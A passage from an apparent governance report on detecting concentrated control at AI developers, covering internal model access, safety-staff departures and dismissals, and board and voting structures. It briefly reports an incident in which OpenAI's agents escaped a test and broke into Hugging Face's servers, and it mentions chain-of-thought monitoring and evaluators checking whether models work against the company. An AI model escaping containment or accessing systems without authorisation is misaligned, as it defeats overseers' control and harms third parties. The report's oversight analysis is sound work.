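The safety explanation fits Model 2 less well, and Anthropic didn't give that explanation. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release. That would be more convincing if only a few researchers had been experimenting with the model, but staff were using it heavily. There may still be an innocent reason, because turning a model into a product takes work on filters, documentation and customer support, and a company may not bother if it expects to have something better in a few months.

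Safety concerns could also make the release gap permanent. Mills reports that people at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models internal, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees she spoke to feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which means they expected executives to release too much. Employees would be unlikely to voice that fear if executives were hoarding models for themselves. Still, keeping models internal would remove the limit that public release places on the access gap, even if the reasons for doing so were good.

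Scarce computing power is a plausible cause of the gap because the largest models are expensive to run for millions of customers. One participant in an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), predicted that companies would keep their biggest models and use them to train cheaper ones for sale, a process called distillation. The participant added that selling the biggest model would also let rivals distil it. If cost were the main reason, a company could still sell that model at a high price or with strict limits on use, so refusing to sell it at any price suggests another reason.

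Of the reasons for delaying a release, regulation has the most data behind it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares when 375 language model releases reached the United States, the European Union and Britain. The releases were by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It attributes nine mainly to other causes, including limited computing power, missing language support and products that weren't ready.

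GovAI's study doesn't show that regulation causes most release gaps, because it measured only how long Europeans waited after Americans got a model. If a company holds a model back from everyone for six months and then launches it worldwide on one day, the study records no delay. Safety testing normally delays a launch everywhere, so it would rarely show up in this data, whereas delays caused by European privacy law show up every time. The study is better evidence that European rules explain little of the release gap for the strongest models. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. EU users waited 71 days for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but EU programmers could use the model as soon as American ones could. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached Europe late.

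American rules may now matter more. According to GovAI, US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable and the invitation-only version of Mythos. A forecaster who saw only that a strong model had been withdrawn would have been wrong to attribute the decision to the company's leaders.

A gap between internal and released models may reflect commercial timing, which is the explanation hardest to distinguish from a concentration of control. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell its competitors the tools that speed up its own research. Their example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but that the company did not plan to release for months. Of the 20 participants in the interview study who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only four expected public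 release. The sample is small, and the participants were predicting what companies would do, not describing what they had done. Participants also named pressures to release, such as the need for revenue and a culture of boasting.

A company that holds back its best model to stay ahead of its rivals would still want as many of its own researchers as possible to use it. So the release gap can widen for commercial reasons without any access gap. To find out whether there is an access gap, a forecaster needs to know who uses the model inside the company.

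### Facts that would reveal an access gap

The most useful fact would be how many employees can use the strongest model and roughly how senior they are. As with the number of people who approve decisions, a drop is the sign to look for. If a company with 5,000 staff reported that 1,500 of them could use its best model, and its next report gave the number as 60, mostly managers, that would be strong evidence of concentration unless the company had just restricted access because of a theft.

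A single count of employees with access to the newest model would miss differences in the kind of access they have. An engineer might be able to use it through a coding tool with every filter on, while a small group has the helpful-only version, which refuses very little. It would also help to know who approves access to the top tier, whether permission expires, and whether executives have to apply like everyone else.

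If the company logs every request to its models, someone can later find out what the chief executive asked for. This works only if the logs include the chief executive's requests and someone he can't dismiss can read them. A leader would probably get the unmonitored use that Davidson and his co-authors warn about through an exemption from logging.

Charnock and colleagues provide a table of what developers should disclose about their internal models. They ask for the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and any access tiers, because this can help outsiders assess how concentrated control over internal systems is. They also ask how interactions are logged and what share of computing power internal models receive. The four disclosures they consider most important and least burdensome for companies include how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models,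 but not who has access. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly wants companies to report signs of insider threat mainly to regulators, in confidence, according to the institute's summary of its report on risk reporting. Confidentiality makes sense for a list of the people with access, which would help a spy choose whom to bribe. Publishing a total is much less risky, because a thief gains almost nothing from learning that, say, 1,500 people can use a model and 40 can use it without filters.

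Companies have published little about how many of their staff can use internal models. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as widely used internally in the later stages of its development, and it tested the model's behaviour for 24 hours before giving it to staff more broadly. It said Model 2 was used "heavily". In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also said that its technical employees can read the passages it removed from the public version, though this is access to information rather than to a model. These statements all suggest that many people at Anthropic had access, but none of them includes a number. If a later report described the best model as available to "a small team", that would be a sign that control is concentrating.

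The August report contains a partial example of narrow access. Anthropic does not expect to deploy Model 1 widely, inside or outside the company, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so few staff are likely to use it. But Model 1 is about as capable as Mythos 5, so anyone who has it gains little over a colleague using Mythos 5. Such narrow access would be alarming if the model were far more capable than the others.

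Results from unreleased models also give indirect evidence of who can use those models. Alpöge, who used an unreleased version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, is a staff mathematician at Anthropic, not an executive. So in November 2026 at least one researcher could use one of the company's most advanced models, though he thought it wise to message the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about going public before announcing his result.

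Fuller access doesn't always go to senior people. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's contractors held 133 million conversations with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off, over 11 months ending in April 2026. This was a safety failure, and it gave fuller access to people far from the company's leadership. A forecaster who heard only that some people were using Anthropic's models without filters might have guessed that those people were senior.

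The closest thing to a comparison between companies is a Future of Life Institute survey that covered OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai. One question was about the safeguards each company requires when it deploys a model widely among its own staff. Two companies said they give staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time, and only if they apply with a legitimate research need. One of the two also logs all prompts and outputs and keeps them for at least 30 days. Another company said its safeguards depend on the product and the type of harm.

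The answers on safety testing varied just as much. One company has no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another requires the same effort as for a public release. One had outside testers examine its model before broad internal use, another did so afterwards, and a third was somewhere in between. OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, its published safety rules, which require extra safeguards for models at the "Critical" level of ability even during development, and said it had no such model. By August 2026 that answer was out of date or nearly so, because OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

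The companies supplied these answers themselves, and nobody outside has confirmed them. The questions also don't cover whether executives follow the same rules as everyone else, how many people have access, or who reads the logs. A company could truthfully say that staff must apply for a helpful-only model while its chief executive has permanent access to one.

Outside assessors who work inside a company could find out whether its executives have models that their staff lack. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, to examine its safety work from within. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months and will publish a report that covers internal deployment, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo will examine whether AI models work against the company and whether anyone would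 notice, not whether executives have better models than their staff.

The terms would make the second question hard to answer even if an assessor asked it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who had lost access to the best model could therefore tell Apollo who still had it only with OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,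 Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

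## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

An engineer who can't talk freely to an assessor can still resign, and if she is well known, outsiders will hear about it. When safety staff leave, the developer loses people who could have objected, but outsiders may learn of a dispute they couldn't otherwise have seen.

A departure can remove an internal check on the company or reveal a dispute to outsiders without doing both. If a head of safety leaves to look after a sick parent, the company loses a check, but outsiders learn nothing about its disputes. A junior researcher who resigns with an angry public letter does reveal a dispute, but she probably never had the power to stop anything. A successor with the same authority and equal independence can restore a lost check, so after a departure a forecaster should find out whether the job still exists and still has its powers.

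### What different exits reveal

A resignation with a stated reason gives outsiders the most detail, but it is evidence of concentrating control only if the reason concerns who makes decisions. A statement such as "The chief executive released the model over my team's objection, and our approval is no longer needed" would be strong evidence of concentration inside the company. "The company is moving too fast" criticizes the decision itself, which a large committee could also have made.

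Most people leave without a public explanation, so a silent exit is weak evidence. Dismissals are different because leaders choose them and could use them to remove people who object. But companies also dismiss people for leaks, misconduct and poor work. They seldom discuss individual cases, so the public may hear a detailed account only from the person dismissed.

When a company dissolves a safety team or makes it report to a different executive, outsiders can learn from the change without knowing why anyone left. The company usually confirms the change, which may directly affect whose agreement a decision needs. Of the events outsiders regularly hear about, a changed reporting line is therefore the most informative about control, as long as they can find out which powers moved with it. A resignation letter that named a lost power would be more informative, but no such loss is among the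 reported reasons for the prominent resignations of 2026.

### The losses of 2024

OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, quit in April. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May. They had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and distributed its work elsewhere in the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who followed Sutskever and Leike by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

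These losses are weak evidence about who controls OpenAI in late 2026. The company has since hired other safety researchers and later dismissed three of them.

### Resignations in 2026

Two resignations drew attention in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced hers in the New York Times and objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she doubted OpenAI would keep its promises to label adverts and stop them from influencing answers. Her disagreement was clear, but it concerned a product. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which hints at pressure without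 identifying who applied it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September got far more coverage. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He was not on the safety staff, so his exit removed no formal check. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He was describing a company whose employees broadly share a strategy they find frightening, which is nearly the opposite of one where a few leaders have overruled everyone else.

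David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned around the end of September. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised a culture of "unimpeded optimism" and said that OpenAI was not being careful enough as it rushed between launches, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's complaint was again about speed and culture, but his departure is more relevant than Coxon's because a less independent successor could make the system cards less useful to outsiders.

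OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, less than a year after she joined. Josh Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and then become chief futurist, reportedly left too. Tom's Guide gives no reason for either exit and warns against assuming that they left over a shared disagreement. If OpenAI doesn't replace Bakalar, though, her role will be gone too.

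### Safety teams under a research executive

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July, which makes his departure more informative than a resignation alone. He had held the post since 2024, when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found a start-up. OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The chief research officer argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

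A good argument for this arrangement is that safety researchers who join a project early can influence choices they could only criticise at the end. But an independent safety team can resist people whose job is to make a model more capable, which is harder when both groups answer to the same executive.

The effect on control depends on how approvals worked before. If a launch used to need separate approval from a research executive and a safety executive, Glaese may now give both, which would leave one fewer approver. If the safety executive only gave advice, the number of approvers hasn't changed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the change may have been smaller than it looked. Safety findings could still delay a release after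 the change, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

In just over two years, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, disbanded its Mission Alignment team and merged the management of its safety and research teams. Its leaders may have chosen these changes for efficiency, but the pattern is worrying because each one left fewer safety groups with a separate leader who could object.

Control can also pass to fewer executives when someone leaves for reasons unrelated to a dispute. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, left in the same month because of a chronic medical condition. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, kept the product responsibilities he had taken on during her medical leave, and PYMNTS cites a CNBC report that OpenAI did not plan to replace her.

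New hires can offset such losses. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI had hired a head of preparedness earlier in the year. Preparedness is the company's work on dangerous model abilities, so this hire added a senior person to the part of the company most likely to find a reason for delay.

### The dismissals of 1 October

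On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three were fairly recent recruits. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute.

Much of their work was on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which people can read to catch misbehaviour. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to develop designs that would hide this reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

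*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction republished by Hindustan Times, describes how OpenAI fired three researchers after a leak investigation. OpenAI began the investigation after The Information reported on 1 September that the company's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. The company fired them a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

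OpenAI's accusations against the three safety researchers it fired became more serious over time but no more specific. The company first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 9 October its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports.

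The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says the company objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

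OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the executive had given her access for recruiting, that she later asked IT to remove it, and that she reported the matter within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, which leaves the charge against Wang unclear.

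A company honestly tracing a leak would question the people in touch with its main suspect. It might also see disappearing messages as an attempt to hide evidence, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice. OpenAI isn't alone in keeping model designs strictly secret. When Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, it still didn't let its staff share model architectures. OpenAI had also fired a researcher over an alleged leak before, Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, who said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

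On the other hand, a leader who wanted to cut safety staff off from outsiders might have done much the same. All three were outspoken, and two had official reasons for contact with outside organisations. Without written reasons, their colleagues also can't tell which conduct to avoid.

Later events weaken this suspicion but do not remove it. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but six weeks later METR was one of the four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Restrictions on contact between assessors and employees still apply, and Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on.

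The dismissals are modest evidence of concentrating control. They may weaken checks by more than the loss of three people, because remaining staff may become afraid to object. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody outside has surveyed the staff, so the extent of the fear is unknown. Clear published rules on contact with outside safety groups, which the three asked for in their letter, would help reduce that fear and would make any later dismissal easier to judge.

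### How often exits cluster by chance

News stories often treat several departures close together as a sign of trouble, but clusters are common even when nothing is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team has 30 members and that 15% of them leave in an ordinary year. That is 4.5 exits a year, or an average of 1.125 a quarter. If people leave independently of one another, the Poisson formula, which turns an average into the probability of each possible count, gives the chance of three or more exits in a quarter:

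1 − e^(−1.125) × (1 + 1.125 + 1.125²/2) ≈ 0.105

So the team will lose three or more people by chance in about one quarter in ten. A forecaster who watches five such teams for a year has 20 chances to see a cluster like this, and the probability of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.895^20, or about 89%.

The likelihood ratio of such a cluster is at most 1/0.89, or about 1.1, by the base-rate rule in section two. The table extends the example to larger clusters.

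| Exits from one team in a quarter | Chance for one chosen team and quarter | Chance of at least one case among five teams in a year | Highest possible likelihood ratio when watching all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 10% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 4 or more | 2.8% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 5 or more | 0.6% | 11% | 9 |

A forecaster who started at 10% and found one cluster of three somewhere among the five teams should raise her estimate to at most 11%. If she had chosen the team and quarter in advance, the limit would be about 51%.

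The 15% in the example is plausible. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people left at a steady rate, those figures would imply yearly losses of about 11%, 12% and 18%. They cover more than safety staff, who may leave at a different rate.

Some clusters of departures are too large for ordinary turnover to explain. At least 11 safety researchers left OpenAI between April and August 2024, counting Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and the eight people named by Fortune. Even if the group had 100 people and 15% left each year, the chance of 11 or more leaving in five months would have been about 5%. With 30 people, the chance would have been negligible.

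The assumption of independence is too simple because departures influence each other. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, cited a shift in the company's culture after many important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. One exit with an innocent cause can lead to several more, so clusters should happen more often than the formula predicts. Such clusters can still matter, because a team may lose its ability to object even if nobody intended it.

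### Evidence from company boards

The evidence on whether departures predict trouble is better in other industries. In a 2017 study, the finance scholars Rüdiger Fahlenbach, Angie Low and René Stulz examined companies after the unexpected departure of independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for its management. These companies went on to have worse share performance and operating results, and they were more likely to correct their published accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. Share prices also fell when the departures were announced.

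The study tried to separate whether losing a director caused later trouble or whether directors left because they saw trouble coming. A director's death leaves the same empty seat as a resignation but gives no information about the company. So if losing a director caused the bad outcomes, they should also follow deaths. The evidence fitted the second explanation better.

For AI companies, this is some support for treating a departure as a sign of a hidden problem, and less support for expecting the vacancy itself to cause harm. The comparison is loose, though. A board has perhaps ten members, who see the accounts and risk their reputations in a scandal, whereas a safety researcher sees models and may know little about the chief executive's plans. The outcomes were also financial, and a company could do very well for its shareholders while two people took control of it.

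### What hides or exaggerates a dispute

Legal terms can keep departing staff quiet. From 2019 or earlier, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because Kokotajlo refused to sign and shared the details with Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then said it would release most former employees from the terms. Silence from employees who left before that date is therefore weak evidence that they had no concerns. For later departures, it would help to know whether a company still asks departing staff to promise silence.

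Unvested equity, meaning shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough, affects when people leave. Someone with a large payment due in six months may wait, so outsiders learn of the dispute late. Leaving early means giving up money, which makes a stated reason for leaving more believable. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested, but he kept equity in OpenAI and later promised to donate its value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). This is evidence that he was sincere, but his complaint was about a race rather than about who decides.

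A stock market listing also makes departures harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Once employees can sell theirs, some will have enough money to retire, start a company or work for a charity. Departures would probably rise in 2027 even if everyone were content with how the company was run.

Safety researchers may also leave for better pay or more influence at rival companies and new start-ups. Weng's start-up is one example, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. When someone leaves because of both a disagreement and a pay rise, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

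Press attention can make the number of departures seem to rise when it hasn't. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public interest surged after Coxon's post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. A researcher who quit in October was therefore much more likely to make the news than one who quit in March. Robinson acknowledged in his essay that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché".

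A forecaster can avoid some of this by choosing whom to track before anyone leaves. She could list the heads of each company's safety teams and the lead authors on its safety papers, then check every quarter whether they are still there, what job they hold and whom they report to. One suitable paper is the 2025 article on monitoring chains of thought, whose authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The method would miss junior staff, but it would count silent exits and promotions as well as dramatic resignations.

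### The leverage of staff who stay

Employees who remain can also restrain their leaders, as long as their skills are scarce. In *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist who invests in AI reports that one accomplished AI technologist told him perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but some researchers were earning $5 million or more a year in early 2025, when he wrote.

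He also describes the limits of this power. Probably no single employee can stop a release, and leaders control the training budgets. When researchers resign because they can't change a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas. So their leverage depends on many people acting together, and a company could lose its most outspoken staff one at a time without provoking a collective response.

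More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. By mid-September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the idea of pacing.

The letter's effect is hard to know because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation added to the same pressure. Both companies paused some training, but OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan reports. The signatures may have had more effect on how leaders talked about the pace of development than on who set that pace.

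Current employees have also criticised their companies by name. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Public disagreement from people who keep their jobs is evidence that a check still works. It would be worth recording whether Hubinger, Marks and the letter's signatories are still employed and still speaking publicly a year later.

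Wang signed the letter too, and she coined the word "pacing" in its title. The dismissal of one signatory out of 394 is no evidence that OpenAI punished people for signing. But if signatories left at twice the rate of similar colleagues over the next year, the leverage of those who stayed would look much weaker.

The Brookings commentary raises the idea of employees lobbying for an elected representative on the company's board. That would give them a vote even if they were easy to replace.

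## Changes in boards, voting rights and safety rules

An employee on a company's board would have perhaps one vote in seven. How far that vote could restrain the chief executive depends on what the board can decide, who can replace its members and whether people would carry out its decisions. Legal documents set out the board's powers and how its members are chosen, so outsiders can sometimes see a change in control directly instead of inferring it from other signs. These documents don't show whether staff would follow the board. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the directors who had fired the chief executive resigned.

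### Where each change would show

A board normally dismisses a chief executive by majority vote, so its size and its empty seats matter. Removal takes five votes on a board of nine and four on a board of six. When a director joins or leaves a company listed on an American stock exchange, the company has to file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. Its yearly proxy statement, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists the directors, the board's committees and the voting power of the largest shareholders. Private companies don't have to publish either document.

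Shareholders elect directors unless some other body has that right, and a company can give one class of shares ten votes each and another class none. The certificate of incorporation sets these rights, and anyone can buy a copy from the state where the company is incorporated. A company that sells shares to the public must also explain these voting rights in its prospectus.

A trust or foundation can hold the right to choose a company's directors while owning little or none of the company. Trust agreements are usually private, but an American charitable foundation publishes a yearly tax return, Form 990, which names the foundation's own directors.

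A charter can also commit a company to a purpose besides profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. This is a weak check, since under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. A change of purpose can go unnoticed for a long time. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up that status by May 2024, but CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, based on state records.

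If a company publishes its safety committee's charter, outsiders can read what powers the committee has. A safety framework usually says who approves exceptions. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, along with their reasons. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions to see whether approval is still required from the same people.

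### Who is in charge at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In an October 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit that controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation controls the Group despite its minority stake because it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

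The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have challenged the deal, attached conditions to it. Delaware's statement of no objection (October 2025) leaves the Safety and Security Committee with the Foundation. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the Group. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

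These are stronger terms than most companies accept, but almost the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so Foundation directors who disciplined the Group's board would have been disciplining themselves and their colleagues. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also on the Group's board. Kolter already counted, so OpenAI needed only one more by late October 2026. Comparing the two lists of directors shows whether it complied and, more usefully, whether the number of directors who serve only on the Foundation's board has grown since.

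OpenAI's other shareholder rights are harder to see. The company filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*) but doesn't plan to list until 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*).

Google DeepMind has no shareholders of its own. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes through shares with ten votes each. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis has more people above him than the heads of the other four developers do, but all of those people work for Alphabet or own shares in it. Alphabet's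 proxy statement would show a change in the founders' votes, and Britain's company register would show a change in the directors of DeepMind's British subsidiary.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive, and he holds about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. His board could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. On 21 October 2026, Meta announced that it would give shareholders one new non-voting share for each share they held, effective 19 January, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A stockholder challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery within a week. Non-voting shares would let Zuckerberg sell or give away part of his wealth, and let Meta pay its staff in stock, without reducing his share of the votes. The plan would therefore preserve his control without increasing it, which a forecaster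 who watches only for rising concentration would miss.

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes SpaceX's listing as having concentrated power with Musk. SpaceX's filings are now the place to look for changes at xAI, though a company that launches rockets may say little in them about who approves an AI model.

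| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the chief executive | Where a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Group's board, which the Foundation can replace | Attorneys general's statements, the Foundation's tax return, a future prospectus |
| Anthropic | The trust (four of seven) and the founders' company (normally the rest) | A majority of the board | Form 8-K, proxy statement |
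| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's proxy statement, Britain's company register |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, whose members he can replace | Proxy statement, court filings |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Musk dominates | In practice, Musk | SpaceX's filings |

### What Anthropic changed before its listing

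Anthropic has left the fullest public record of a change in control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, says that these directors will make up a majority of the board, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives as four of seven seats. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to act through the directors it elects.

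For much of 2026, directors elected by the trust were not a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), lists who had elected each director as of 7 October. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, a few weeks after Narasimhan joined in April and filled the last of the four seats. That left three directors on each side, and the company's certificate let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have approved a launch that the trust's three directors opposed and the other three supported.

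An empty seat is weak evidence of intent. Kreps presumably left over a conflict of interest, loops suggests, and the trust was responsible for replacing him. But the vacancy reduced the trust's power without anyone changing a rule, and a forecaster who read only the certificate would have missed it.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote was a deliberate change. The Legal 500 found no founder share in the first of Anthropic's seven published prospectus drafts, and a later draft added it. Investors used to elect one director separately, but now the founders' company normally decides all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute the founders' majority, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, and the founder share has no fixed expiry date.

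The founders' company has seven members because it leaves out Ben Mann. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Without him, a majority is four people rather than five. Each continuing founder has one vote, so if two more left, three people would be enough. If the founders can't reach a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, which would leave the decision to outside shareholders. A forecaster therefore has reason to record every founder's departure, whatever the cause.

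Most of these facts became public late. Anthropic filed its first draft confidentially around the beginning of June, almost five months before it made the filing public. OpenAI's drafts should also become public if it lists in 2027, and comparing them would show which powers its leaders added from one draft to the next.

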